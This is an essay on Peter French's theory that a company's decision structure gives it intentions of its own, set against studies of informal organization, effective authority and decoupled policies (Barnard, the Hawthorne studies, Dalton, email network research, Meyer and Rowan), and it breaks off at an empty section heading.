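# Organizational charts, actual decision-making and the intentions of organizations

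## How a decision structure is said to give a company intentions

People speak of organizations as if they had purposes of their own. A newspaper may report that an oil company intends to sell its refineries, or a prosecutor may allege that a bank meant to mislead its customers. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about whether such sentences can be literally true. Goto's (後藤) survey of the controversy over companies as moral agents, *会社道徳主体性（corporate moral agency）をめぐる論争*, distinguishes two camps. Methodological individualists, such as Max Weber, hold that a group is nothing beyond its members and that "the company decided" is shorthand for what some of them did. Methodological collectivists, following Émile Durkheim, reply that an organization outlives its members and that its conduct cannot be reduced to theirs.

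In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French gave the collectivist side a much-discussed argument about business companies. French pointed out that a company has a chart of posts and rules that settle which decisions count as its own. Together, he argued, these turn what particular people do into something the company does for its own reasons. A structure-based account is any view that an organization has intentions because a decision structure turns its members' acts into acts of the organization.

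### Accountability, intention and the mob

French's article starts from an attack by Tom Wicker, a New York Times columnist, on the Gulf Oil Corporation over an advertisement that spread the blame for the energy crisis across all of society. French wanted to know what sense it makes to blame Gulf itself, as a member of the moral community.

French distinguishes two senses of responsibility. In the first, calling someone or something responsible identifies who or what caused an event. In the second, it means holding a party accountable, so that the party has to answer to someone for what happened. Accountability depends on an existing relationship, and *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on French's article, lists contracts, promises, hirings and appointments among the things that create one. French is concerned with accountability, which requires that the event resulted from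 something the party did and that the party did it intentionally.

French took the meaning of "intentionally" from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson defined someone as the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman flips a switch and wakes the dog without meaning to. She is still the agent of waking the dog, because her act can also be described as "turning on the light", which she did intentionally. French's whole argument depends on the definition allowing one event to have several descriptions, only some of which show an intention.

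French calls something a "moral person" if it can be the subject of a true statement of accountability and cannot be eliminated from that statement. If "Gulf Oil is accountable for this" could always be replaced by a list of accountable managers, Gulf would not be a moral person. So French has to show that some events can be truly described as ones in which the company itself intended something.

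Whatever a company does is done by people who usually have reasons of their own, which makes it hard to attribute intentions to the company itself. French argued that if a company's behavior could be reduced to these people's intentions, there would be "no way to distinguish between corporations and mobs". Metzger and Dalton quote this line in *Seeing the Elephant*, their study of the debate from the standpoint of organization theory. French later named the two kinds of group in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). An aggregate is merely a collection of people, while a conglomerate is an organization whose identity goes beyond the identities of the people in it, so it can remain the same organization as they come and go.

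French's argument relies on a contrast between companies and mobs that not everyone accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), most defenders of collective responsibility exclude mobs because a mob has no procedure for making decisions. Larry May and Raimo Tuomela do not exclude them. May thinks a mob can be responsible as a group when some members do harm and the rest help or fail to stop them. French can accept much of this, since a group may share blame without having a purpose distinct from those of its members. French needs only the narrower claim that companies have something mobs lack that could supply such a purpose.

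### The chart and the recognition rules

Peter French argues that a company has intentions because it has a corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure. This consists of an organizational chart, which shows the posts, their levels and the lines of responsibility between them, and a set of recognition rules, by which people identify a decision as the company's own. French compares the chart to the grammar of corporate decision-making and the recognition rules to its logic.

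The comparison is a little obscure, and French's readers have used games to explain it. The lecture notes use chess, where the grammar is the list of pieces, the logic is the set of moves open to each, and the game is more than the movement of any one piece. Goto uses baseball, which perhaps makes the point better. Under the grammar, each side has nine players, one of whom is the pitcher. Under the logic, a batter who gets round the diamond scores a run, and three outs end the side's turn. Without rules of this sort, a man who jogs round a field touching four bags hasn't scored. In the same way, three people who raise their hands in a room haven't made a decision for a company unless they hold certain posts and some rule makes raising hands count.

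Recognition rules come in two kinds. Rules of procedure set how the company reaches a decision: a group at one level decides collectively, a higher level ratifies, and for some decisions the process repeats up to the top. French locates these rules partly in the organizational chart, since it shows which level answers to which. Rules of policy concern content. A decision counts as the company's only if it is also an instance of the company's general policy, which French calls the "basic belief of the corporation", a phrase borrowed from G. C. Buzby of the Chilton Company. French distinguishes this from the image that the company presents to the public. On Goto's reading of French, an observer would find the basic belief in the charter, the statements of basic policy and mission, and top management's messages in annual reports.

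French requires a company's decision to follow its procedures and fit its policies. Suppose a board follows the correct procedure in voting to give the firm's warehouses to the chairman's cousin, but the gift fits no company policy. Or suppose a junior salesman signs a contract that suits the company's policy of expansion, but has no authority to sign it. Neither act would count as the company's decision under French's rules.

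French holds that the chart and the rules, operating together, achieve a "subordination and synthesis" of what many people intend and do. Information and proposals come in from different levels, pass through the stages of approval, and become one decision. French says that the structure thereby *incorporates* the acts of human beings. A later formulation adds that it can incorporate the behavior of machines in the same way.

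### Gulf Oil joins a cartel

French illustrates the theory with Gulf Oil, Wicker's target. Three executives, X, Y and Z, must decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They are at the top of Gulf's organizational chart, and a vote among them is an authorized procedure for such questions. All three vote in favor.

One event has now occurred, and it has two descriptions:

- Executive X votes for joining the cartel.
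- Gulf Oil decides to join the cartel.

French makes three claims about how the votes of X, Y and Z are related to Gulf's decision. The two are causally inseparable, since X, Y and Z cannot all vote to join while Gulf, by that same procedure, decides to stay out. Neither causes the other, because under the rules the voting is the deciding, just as flipping the switch was turning on the light. And they have different causal ancestors, by which French means that different reasons lie behind them.

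The argument depends on this last claim. The executives may have voted as they did for all sorts of reasons. French supposes that X may have taken a bribe. The bribe would explain X's vote but not why Gulf joined the cartel. Gulf joined because its policy is to increase its profits. Joining serves that policy, so Gulf had a reason to join whether or not X was bribed.

French holds that when a company's act is "consistent with the implementation of established corporate policy", it is proper to say that the company did it for reasons of its own. In 1979 he took having a reason to mean having a desire and a belief, so he adds that the act was "caused by a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief" and was in that sense intentional. In the example, the desire is for profit and the belief is that the cartel will bring it.

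This condition applies only to acts that already count as the company's under the chart and the procedure. It requires only that the act fit the policy. Nobody at Gulf needs to have had the policy in mind while voting, so a company can have an intention that none of its executives shares.

The condition is also rather weak for the conclusion that French draws from it. On the Davidsonian view, a person's desire and belief must *cause* an act, not merely match it, for the act to be intentional. A man who wants his rival out of the way and then runs him over by accident has not done so intentionally. If bribes moved all three executives, it is hard to see how Gulf's desire for profit helped cause the outcome. French's answer, so far as the 1979 theory has one, is that a company has an interest in whatever promotes its established goals, regardless of its directors' passing self-interest, and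 that these goals are narrower and steadier than those of human beings. That explains why joining was in Gulf's interest, but it does not quite show that Gulf joined because of that interest.

Goto raises a related difficulty. French does not treat the company's intention as the sum of its members' intentions, or even as the intention of top management, which leaves unclear who forms it and how. People write a company's policies, and if private motives can lie behind a vote, they can also lie behind the adoption of a policy.

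### Velasquez's objection

Manuel Velasquez, a professor of business ethics, replied to French in 1983. Velasquez agrees that companies act and that their acts cannot be fully reduced to the acts of their members, but argues that companies cannot act *intentionally* in the sense that blame requires, because that takes a unity of mind and body. The agent must form a plan and then carry it out by moving its own limbs. In a 2003 essay, Velasquez compared a company's intentions to the beliefs that children assign to toy soldiers. The children agree to treat the soldiers as enemies who believe certain things about each other, but the agreement does not change what goes on inside a soldier.

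Metzger and Dalton object that Velasquez rigs the argument by starting from a definition of agency that only a human being could meet. That seems fair, but part of the argument survives. Velasquez observes that people create policies and procedures through intentional acts, and that these take effect only when other people freely choose to follow them. A defender of French can accept this and still believe in corporate intentions, but has to address companies whose members choose not to follow the policies.

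### From desires and beliefs to plans

French revised the theory in a 1995 book and in the article *Integrity, Intentions, and Corporations* (1996). One of the two changes Goto identifies is that French replaced the word "person" with "actor", because "person" had caused more confusion than clarity and a thing's likeness to a human being does not affect whether it qualifies as an actor. French did not withdraw the claim that a company can bear moral responsibility.

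The other change was more fundamental. French had come to see that the desire-and-belief model undermined the theory it was supposed to support. On that model, an intention to do something in the future is always reducible to a suitable combination of desires and beliefs. Finding a company's intention therefore means finding desires and beliefs, and the obvious place to look is in the minds of its employees. The company's intention is then either a metaphor or really the intention of those employees.

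The replacement came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as states in their own right. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he distinguishes future-directed intentions, such as intending to start one's car later today, from present-directed ones, such as intending to start it now. His theory centers on the future-directed kind, which belong to larger plans. Besides executing plans, people form them, keep to them, fill in the details, revise or reconsider them, and reject new plans that would conflict with existing ones.

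French applied this account of intention to companies, and it suits them. It is natural to say that a mining firm has a ten-year plan for copper, that the plan rules out certain other investments, and that the firm's regional offices are still working out the details, though it is awkward to say that the firm craves copper.

Goto points out that French, unlike Bratman, treats plans as a substitute for desires and beliefs. In Bratman's theory, plans supply a framework that poses problems and rules out inadmissible options, and the agent then weighs the remaining options in light of what she wants and believes. French keeps the framework but drops the desires and beliefs. Perhaps a company's policies and records can take their place, but that would need a separate argument.

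In the 1996 article, the CID structure still permits us to describe the coordinated acts of many people as one act of the company. We now describe the company as having acted with the intention of carrying out a corporate plan, or part of one. French still denies that we need to translate such statements into statements about the human beings who happen to be the company's agents. Metzger and Dalton add that in his later work French calls the CID structure the organization's "character" and puts more emphasis on how it shapes the behavior of the people inside the organization.

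The revision still changes what to look for in a structure. A policy can exist as a sentence in a manual that nobody opens, but a plan in Bratman's sense probably cannot, because it has to rule out some options and guide the search for means. If a company's written plan does neither, it is hard to say why it counts as the company's plan rather than a document about one.

### Three things that "structure" can mean

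French writes of *the* structure of a company, but the word covers several things that can differ from one another. The formal structure consists of the posts, reporting lines, procedures and policies that an organization officially lays down. The informal organization consists of the contacts, habits, loyalties and rules among members that no official document lays down. The enacted structure consists of the roles and rules that members actually follow and treat as binding, whether written or not.

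A hospital might have a written rule that the head of pharmacy must approve every new drug. In practice, doctors who want a drug first ask a senior nurse. They drop the request if she is against it, and the head of pharmacy signs if she is for it. The approval rule belongs to the formal structure, while the doctors' trust in the nurse and the coffee breaks at which they consult her belong to the informal organization. Her veto is part of the enacted structure if the staff would rebuke a colleague who went behind her back, but not if they merely find her advice useful and would ignore it on a busy day. The signature may well be part of the enacted structure too, if nobody would dispense a drug without it. The enacted structure can therefore include both written and unwritten rules, but only those that members of the organization treat as binding.

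French's texts support both the view that his theory needs a company's formal structure and the view that it needs the company's actual decision-making. French has good reason to begin with the chart and the policy statements, which are formal. They survive changes of staff, they give a company something that a mob lacks, and an observer can consult them without inquiring into anyone's private motives. Yet French also describes the chart as a map of the "corporate power structure", and power depends on who gets obeyed. He also requires that the policy be *established*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French's 1984 book lists standards of conduct that the group enforces among the marks of an organized group, and enforcement requires people to act.

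The Gulf Oil example shows why the formal structure is not enough. The vote of X, Y and Z counts as Gulf joining the cartel only because other people at Gulf will treat the matter as settled and act on it. If they had ignored such votes for years and waited for the retired founder to telephone, the vote would still be Gulf's decision according to the chart, but Gulf would do whatever the founder said.

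French could hardly appeal to the informal organization as a whole instead, because it includes the friendships, grudges and private favors that the theory is meant to keep apart from the company's own reasons. But an unwritten rule that everyone treats as binding can fix who decides and what counts as a decision just as well as a written one. If French admitted such rules, though, nobody could read the structure off a chart any longer, and the line between a company and a mob would blur, because a street gang can also have ranks and binding customs.

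The theory therefore requires the decision structure a company actually follows, but French identifies it by means of the formal one. The difference doesn't show in his Gulf Oil example because he stipulates that the people at the top of the chart really do decide. Metzger and Dalton doubt that charts are generally so accurate, and the philosophers John Danley and Alan Strudler have raised other objections. Bratman's later account of institutions offers French's side a possible reply. How much this matters depends on how often real organizations depart from their charts, which sociologists have been studying since the 1930s.

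## Informal organization and who decides in practice

Peter French's theory works well for a company in which the people at the top of the chart actually make the decisions. To learn how common such companies are, researchers have to find out who has effective authority, the power to decide what an organization does, whether or not a formal post confers it. A managing director may lack this authority while a founder who retired ten years ago still has it.

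Effective authority is hard to observe, so researchers have usually measured how often people email each other, whom they ask for advice, or whom their colleagues consider powerful. These measures can differ from each other and from effective authority. A receptionist may be in contact with everyone in the building but influence almost none of them. An engineer whose advice everybody seeks may shape every proposal and still see the board choose the option she argued against.

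### Barnard's two organizations

Much of this research goes back to *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) by Chester Barnard, then president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. *Chester Barnard and His Images of Organization* (Iino, 1991) traces how Barnard's thinking changed over his life. As a young employee of AT&T, he seems to have pictured an organization as a hierarchy of jobs, which is roughly what an organizational chart shows. By 1938 he had moved away from that picture and defined a formal organization as "a system of consciously coordinated activities or forces of two or more persons".

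The definition includes no posts or reporting lines. Barnard also excluded money, equipment and the people themselves, leaving only the activities that people deliberately coordinate. Two strangers who agree to push a car out of a ditch are therefore a formal organization while they push. Barnard accepted this consequence. He thought that besides familiar organizations such as governments, churches and football teams, there are many millions that form and dissolve within a week, most of them unnamed and lasting a few hours.

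Barnard's "formal organization" differs from an organization's formal structure, though readers often confuse the two. For example, the Empire Club's *Why Do We Need Formal Organization?* credits Barnard with discovering that institutions have two sets of working arrangements, but then describes the formal set as the positions that management prescribes. Iino suggests calling that arrangement of jobs the "organization structure" and keeping "organization" for the coordinated activity. The distinction matters because a company can have a detailed chart and very little coordinated activity that matches it.

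Barnard thought that a formal organization needs people who can communicate, are willing to contribute and share a purpose. Informal organization lacks the shared purpose. *The Theory of Informal Organization* (Isomura, 2020) describes it as the sum of people's interactions, which arises wherever they have personal contact. It still has common results, such as customs and a shared vocabulary. For example, after a few years everyone in an office may know not to phone the accounts department on a Friday afternoon, even though nobody set out to make that a rule.

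Barnard held that informal organization comes first, because people must already be in touch and understand one another a little before they can agree on a purpose. The formal organization they set up then brings them into contact in new ways, and they develop new habits and loyalties within it. *The classical* (2013), an online summary of management theory, gives a strong version of Barnard's conclusion, in which formal organizations arise out of informal ones, then create and require them, and if one fails the other disintegrates.

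Barnard described several functions of informal contacts inside a company. They carry information that is too delicate or vague for an official channel. They keep people willing to work together and to respect authority. They also let employees feel that they are still individuals with choices of their own, which would be difficult if everything at work were official.

French wanted to keep the company's reasons separate from its members' friendships. Barnard claims that the formal organization could not function without those friendships. The two views are compatible, since a board may work well only because its members like each other, yet their friendships need not determine how they vote. A challenge to French would require evidence that informal relations affect what the company decides, as well as whether it can decide at all.

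### Authority from below

Barnard's theory of authority comes closer to showing this. On the ordinary view, authority belongs to a post, and whoever holds the post can give orders. Barnard treated authority as a feature of the order itself. An order has authority if the person who receives it accepts it as governing what he or she does for the organization. If the recipient disobeys, the order had no authority over that person, however senior the sender. Barnard set four conditions for acceptance:

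- The recipient can understand the order and does understand it.
- The recipient believes, at the time, that it is not inconsistent with the organization's purpose.
- The recipient believes, at the time, that it is compatible with his or her personal interests as a whole.
- The recipient is mentally and physically able to carry it out.

An observer can apply French's rules of policy by reading company documents. Barnard's condition about purpose is a similar test, but the person who receives an order applies it, using his or her own idea of what the company is for. A nurse who thinks an order contradicts the purpose of a hospital might not follow it, and the order then fails for reasons that appear in no document.

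People follow many orders without checking the four conditions. Barnard imagined ranking all the orders a person might receive by how acceptable they are. The person would certainly refuse some, others are borderline, and a large group fall within what Barnard called the "zone of indifference", where the person complies without asking whether the order has authority. His example was a soldier in an army that regularly moves its men around a region. The soldier does not care whether he is ordered to town A or town B, because he expected to be moved around. The zone is wider for people who get much more from the organization than they give up for it.

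Informal organization keeps this zone stable. Colleagues put pressure on an employee who refuses ordinary orders, because the refusal threatens an arrangement that benefits them. They also keep up what Barnard considered a fiction, that authority comes down from above. The fiction is useful because it lets people obey without feeling that they have submitted to a particular person.

An obvious objection to Barnard's insistence on consent is that bosses can fire people. *The Concept of Authority* similarly finds this insistence hard to reconcile with the fact that superiors have the last word. It finds a better explanation in the work of Herbert Simon, who developed Barnard's idea into a "zone of acceptance". Decisions about where the zone ends rest on different premises from decisions made inside it. One can then say that subordinates' consent fixes the range of orders that will work, while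 the superior chooses freely within that range. A factory manager may decide alone whether the night shift cleans the machines on Tuesday or Thursday, but may be unable to introduce a seven-day week.

This view is less radical than Barnard's own wording suggests, and probably more accurate. The chart remains important because it identifies who gets to choose within the zone. The view also implies that effective authority over one question can be divided among people at very different levels.

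Barnard showed how finely decision-making may be divided with the example of a telephone company president who orders two poles moved across a street. Barnard estimated that carrying out the order would take perhaps 10,000 decisions by 100 men in 15 places. Most of those decisions are trivial, and nobody would say the men jointly set the company's policy on poles. But with a vaguer order, such as "improve safety", the people who fill in the details may decide most of what the company does.

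Barnard later came to think that the book had neglected responsibility, among other things. During the Second World War he was president of the United Service Organizations, a federation of six independent bodies, including the Salvation Army and the Young Men's Christian Association, that looked after American soldiers. Much of its work depended on volunteers. According to Iino, this experience lay behind Barnard's 1943 distinction between scalar organizations, which are held together by central command, and lateral organizations, which rest on agreement. In a lateral organization, Barnard wrote, "the duty of command and the desire to obey are essentially absent". A chart of such a body can still show a president at the top, but the president's place on it will be a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

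Critics have complained about Barnard's fondness for harmony. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, mentions the charge that the book is too functionalist, meaning that it explains practices by the good they do for the whole. *Incorporating the contrary* goes further and argues that Barnard set up his pairs of opposites to justify the dominance of formal organization. Barnard was an executive reasoning from experience, and he offered little that researchers could check. In his book informal organization mostly helps management, but researchers who watched a group of workers at Western Electric saw it have a different effect.

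### The bank wiring room

The Hawthorne studies took place between 1924 and 1932 at a Western Electric factory in Cicero, Illinois. EBSCO divides them into three sets of experiments, on lighting, on the assembly of telephone relays, and on the wiring of terminal banks. Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric described them in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The early experiments, in which the researchers varied lighting, rest breaks and pay, are better known. The bank wiring study is more relevant here because the researchers mainly observed the workers and changed very little.

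The bank wiring study began in November 1931 with fourteen men: nine who wired the banks, three who soldered the connections and two inspectors. The company moved them into a separate room, where an observer recorded what they did and said. An interviewer talked to them elsewhere. *Relay Assembly Test Room* (2009), an online history of the experiments, reports that output did not change and attributes this partly to an implicit understanding that nobody should exceed what the men considered a fair quota.

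The company's pay scheme should have prevented such an understanding. The men were on group piecework, so each earned more if the group produced more. Management expected every man to work fast and to press his slower colleagues to do the same. The official target was 7,312 connections a day. The men considered two finished units a day's work, which meant 6,000 to 6,600 connections depending on the type. A man who was close to that figure early in the afternoon slowed down.

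The men enforced the norm. They called someone who worked too fast a "rate buster" and might "bing" him, which meant punching him hard on the upper arm. A man who did too little was a "chiseler", and a man who told a supervisor anything that could hurt a colleague was a "squealer". The men also adjusted the figures they reported, so that a good day and a bad day looked much alike. Company rules forbade wiremen and soldermen to trade jobs, but they did so anyway. Their immediate supervisor knew about much of this and allowed it.

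The men explained that if they produced more, the company would raise the target, cut the rate or lay somebody off. Roethlisberger and Dickson were not convinced, partly because none of this had happened to the men themselves, and saw the norm mainly as a way to protect the group from interference. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking work beyond the paycheck* (2011) quotes Roethlisberger's view that workers did "all sorts of nonlogical things" in order to belong. This seems a little unfair, because the Depression was deepening in the winter of 1931 and anyone might reasonably have feared that working faster would cost a colleague his job.

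Whatever the motive, the study is good evidence about effective authority, because the observer recorded what the men did over several months rather than relying on opinions about who had power. Management had set a target for the room's output, but in practice the men settled on a different figure. They punished people for breaking this norm, so it was part of the enacted structure and not just a habit.

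But the men controlled only the ceiling on their output, and had no say in what the factory made, what it charged or whom it hired. Their ceiling did not help them when work ran short in the spring of 1932 and the study ended. In Barnard's terms, they had set one boundary of their zone of indifference. An unwritten rule can also determine what happens in a company without plausibly being the company's own purpose. It would be odd to say that Western Electric *intended* its wiremen to stop at 6,600 connections, although the rule in force required it.

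### Dalton's second chart

The men in the wiring room were near the bottom of the hierarchy, where one might expect some quiet resistance. The American sociologist Melville Dalton studied managers. His *Men Who Manage* (1959) draws on observations from several firms and gives the most detail about a large factory he called Milo, where he had a staff job. Managers there talked to him as a colleague, and many did not know he was studying them.

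Dalton drew a simplified version of Milo's official chart and a second chart that arranged the managers by influence. For the second, he asked fifteen people who had worked closely with the managers to rank them. He then challenged the rankings wherever they conflicted with what he had seen and heard.

The two charts differed at the top. On the official chart, the plant manager, Stevens, was above his assistant, Hardy. On Dalton's second chart they were level, and in meetings Hardy looked like the senior man. Stevens would open with a few nervous remarks and then give way, and the other managers addressed their questions to Hardy, who rarely looked to Stevens for confirmation. The second chart also included Peters, who headed no department, because all the judges agreed he belonged there.

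Dalton measured reputation for influence, and people who talk a lot in meetings may seem more powerful than they are. He also picked judges whom he trusted, and nobody could repeat the exercise because the plant's real name was secret. The differences between the charts are easy to exaggerate, since Hardy was already second in command and rose only one step. The judges were also ranking managers, so the procedure was very unlikely to identify a powerful secretary or union official.

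The book also contains histories of particular decisions, which are harder to dismiss. In one, Milo's management set up a Field Work Department to handle maintenance. The department was supposed to reduce costs, speed up repairs and keep politics out of the allocation of work, and it had experienced staff and official backing. Cliques of managers, small groups held together by shared interests, worked around it until it no longer served its purpose, and management then officially abolished it.

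Here informal groups changed what the organization did on a matter of policy. French could reply that the cliques only made the department useless, and that the people with the power to close it then did so through the proper procedure. He could say that the cliques' interests, like X's bribe in the Gulf Oil example, explain why particular managers acted as they did, while the company's reason for closing the department was that it no longer saved money. This reply has some force for a single episode, but it is weaker if the cliques can usually arrange the facts so that the official procedure produces the answer they want.

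### Maps of advice and trust

Network researchers use questionnaires to try to produce something like Dalton's second chart, which took him years inside a plant to draw. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) explain the technique to managers in *Informal Networks*. Employees say whom they talk to every day, whom they go to for help at least once a week, and whom they would recruit to support a proposal that might be unpopular. The researchers then cross-check the answers, because some people name everybody to avoid giving offense. If Smith claims to talk regularly to Johnson about work, Johnson has to confirm it. A computer program turns the confirmed answers into maps of who communicates with whom, who advises whom and who trusts whom.

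Krackhardt and Hanson's main example is a Californian computer company, which they disguise with invented names. Its chief executive, David Leers, set up a task force to plan a new strategy and chose Tom Harris, a respected technical expert, to lead it. After two months the members were deadlocked, each defending a division. Harris was one of the central figures on the advice map but had only one link on the trust map. People went to him with technical problems but did not trust him to look after their interests.

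Leers appointed a second leader, Bill Benson, whom many people trusted. Within three weeks the members began to talk more openly, and over the next two months they made real progress on a strategy. The maps also showed that Leers had badly misjudged Jim Calder, the head of the largest division. Leers had placed Calder, who regularly told people they were stupid, at the center of the division's trust network, but the employees' answers put him at its edge.

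Leers's mistake seems to be common. Krackhardt and Hanson found that managers usually know the links among the five or six people closest to them but are often wrong about the rest. If so, an observer who asks a chief executive how the company makes decisions may get a description of the enacted structure that is no more reliable than the chart.

Yet each remedy in the story depended on Leers's formal authority as chief executive. He appointed Benson, moved Calder to a special team and promoted John Fleming, who was well placed in both networks, to run the division. The trust network could keep a task force from agreeing on a strategy, but it could not appoint a new leader. The case supports the idea that formal posts and informal standing control different things, roughly as one would expect from Simon's version of Barnard.

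The article is limited as evidence because Krackhardt and Hanson had worked with the companies they describe, and the cases are illustrations for managers rather than tests. Nobody knows what the task force would have done in those months without Benson. Krackhardt and Hanson also report that, among 24 branches of a bank, those with two-way communication between levels were 70% more profitable than those with one-way communication. Two-way communication may have made the branches more profitable, but staff in a thriving branch may also be more willing to talk.

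The maps can also mislead about individuals. One bank manager concluded that the bank could do without a loan officer because he had no links on the trust map. The officer had a close relationship with the bank's largest client, which a map of employees could not show. People may also ask for advice without taking it. The survey question about support for an unpopular proposal probably comes closest to measuring influence over decisions, but the answers describe what people would do, not what they did about an actual proposal.

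### How much the formal units explain

*Fear of the formal* criticizes scholars for encouraging the impression, which these studies might leave, that the chart matters little in practice. It argues that the study of organizations has come to emphasize the informal and spontaneous over the formal, as part of a wider turn against formal organization in the social sciences. Researchers who look for hidden power in a workplace will report the cases where they find it, and a plant where everyone follows the chart gives them little to write about.

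Data on a whole company's messages avoid this kind of selection. For *Discretion Within Constraint*, Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013) obtained email records from the last four months of 2006 for 30,328 employees of a large American information technology firm, which they call BigCo. The firm removed the messages' content but kept the sender, recipients and time. The researchers dropped mass mailings and messages to administrative assistants, which left about 13 million emails. For the main analysis they used 15,240 employees, chosen to resemble the firm's American workforce in rank, function and unit.

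They then considered every possible pair of these employees, about 116 million pairs, and asked what predicted how many emails a pair exchanged. Fewer than one pair in 200 exchanged any. The pairs who did were far from a random selection, as these figures from Kleinbaum and colleagues show:

| What the two employees share | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs who emailed | Emails compared with otherwise similar pairs |
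|---|---|---|---|
| Business unit | 17% | 59% | 6.18 times those of pairs in different units |
| Job function | 32% | 61% | 2.13 times those of pairs in different functions |
| Office building | 1.4% | 14% | 5.53 times those of pairs 100 miles apart |

Belonging to the same business unit was the strongest organizational influence on who emailed whom. Two people in the same unit were even more likely to email each other if they also shared a function and a specialty within that function. Personal preference seemed to matter mostly within these boundaries. For example, pairs of the same gender exchanged more email than mixed pairs, and the gap was wider within a business unit or an office than across them. Kleinbaum and colleagues conclude that the formal structure largely determines whom employees might deal with, and that employees then choose among those people.

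This is serious evidence against the view that people ignore a company's official divisions, but weaker evidence that the chart shows who decides. The researchers knew each person's unit, function, office and salary band, but had to infer reporting lines, committees and task forces from the mass emails that people received together. French's theory depends on lines of responsibility, and the study did not test whether decisions follow them. Frequent messages between colleagues in one unit do not show that their boss makes the decisions, since they may be writing about how to avoid the boss's control.

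The same figures also leave room for a good deal of informal contact, since 41% of the pairs who emailed did not share a business unit. Kalantari, in a recent paper on collaboration, cites the BigCo study to support the claim that the networks through which work gets done often differ markedly from what managers designed. Kleinbaum and colleagues put more emphasis on how closely contact follows the units. Both readings fit the figures, since a chart that predicts contact six times better than chance would still miss many important ties.

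Kleinbaum and colleagues warn that they studied one firm and had no record of phone calls or conversations in the corridor. Employees may also have moved into units where they already had friends, in which case friendship explains both the shared unit and the emails.

In *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms*, Abigail Jacobs and Duncan Watts (2021) examined a much larger collection of messages, 1.8 billion emails from 65 American companies. The networks varied widely from firm to firm, and neither a company's age nor its industry clearly explained their shape, so BigCo's figures may not hold elsewhere.

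Longqi Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, used the emails, calendars, chat messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the first half of 2020. They estimated that the move to remote work cut the share of collaboration time employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. Microsoft did not reorganize its divisions for the move, so some of the contact between groups had evidently depended on people working in the same place, a dependence that organizational charts do not show.

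All of these data concern communication networks, which Monge and Contractor define in *Emergence of Communication Networks* as patterns of contact that people create by exchanging messages. You can't tell from a count of messages whether one was an order or a request, or whether a warning stopped a project or was ignored by everybody. The most influential person in a firm might send very few emails, because other people anticipate what she wants.

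To establish who had effective authority over a decision, a researcher would need to follow a proposal from first suggestion to final action and find out whose refusal would have stopped it. The observer in the bank wiring room came close to this for one narrow question, as did Dalton with the Field Work Department. Both had to spend months in a single workplace, whereas the researchers who covered tens of thousands of employees could only count their contacts. So there is good evidence that people outside the official line of command sometimes settle what an organization does, and that official units shape everyday work, but there is no reliable figure for how often the chart is wrong about who decides. Such a figure would also assume that somebody decides, although some of what organizations do results from no one's decision.

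## Policies not followed and outcomes nobody decided on

In the bank wiring room and at Dalton's factory, somebody decided what happened, even though the official chart did not show who. Other research describes departures from the chart that correcting it would not fix. A company may adopt a policy that nobody expects to carry out, or a committee may make a decision that solves no problem anyone had. These cases may be harder for Peter French's theory than a hidden boss, because there may be nobody whose reasons could replace the official ones.

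### Structures kept for appearance

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations keep adding departments, job titles and procedures if these do not coordinate the work. Dalton and others had found that people often worked in ways that differed from the formal structure. This conflicted with the standard theory, which goes back to Max Weber, that organizations have a formal structure because it is the best way to coordinate complicated work.

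Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt much of their structure to look legitimate. People expect a large firm to have a personnel department, a safety program and modern accounts, and a court may consider a firm without them negligent. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people take them for granted, rightly or wrongly, without checking whether the practice works in a particular organization. A No Smoking sign protects a firm from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. An economic forecast can reassure investors even if nobody at the firm reads it, and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecast as proof that they were careful.

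These structures bring in money and support, but their general rules don't always fit the work. An official curriculum, for example, may not suit the children in a particular classroom. The rules also come from different sources and can contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan remark that everyone from the government down to the individual teacher may claim to decide what schools teach.

An organization that inspected its own work closely would keep exposing these conflicts. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations therefore practice decoupling, which means keeping an official policy or structure for show while doing the work in another way. Managers leave professionals alone, set vague goals and avoid collecting figures on results. For instance, a hospital promises to treat patients rather than to cure them, and tries to ignore its cure rates. The staff sort out practical problems among themselves.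 Barnard had also thought that organizations need informal contacts, but in Meyer and Rowan's account they need them because the formal rules would cause trouble if anyone applied them.

Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraud. Members of the organization assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, overlook anomalies, and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also prefer not to look too closely. *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science* (Healy 2010) quotes a passage on why some scholars, the "realists", resist this idea. They think that rules exist because powerful people want them implemented, so if a rule has no effect, "someone is cheating, or someone is asleep". If Meyer and Rowan are right, a rule can go unimplemented indefinitely without either being true.

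Meyer and Rowan thought organizations vary in this respect, with firms whose output is easy to judge at one end of a range and organizations such as schools at the other. Customers can inspect a car and refuse to buy it, so a car maker has to keep its formal structure fairly close to how it actually works. It is much harder to show that a school has educated a student poorly.

Their article illustrated its argument with examples but did not test it. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (James Westphal and Edward Zajac, 1994) used two decades of data on 570 of the largest American corporations to study plans that were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to long-term results, as investors wanted. A substantial number of companies adopted a plan and then made little or no use of it. This was more common where the chief executive had a lot of power over the board and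 where the company had been performing badly.

The result fits decoupling, since a company could please investors by adopting a plan without carrying it out. But it fits less well with Meyer and Rowan's emphasis on good faith, because a powerful chief executive has an obvious interest in a plan that never takes effect. Some boards may also have adopted a plan sincerely and later changed their minds, which would leave much the same records.

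Decoupling is a problem for French's rules of policy. A company's charter, policy statements and annual reports are supposed to reveal its basic belief, but they are also where it would put a policy kept for show. An observer who has only these documents may be unable to tell the company's basic belief from its public image.

### The garbage can model

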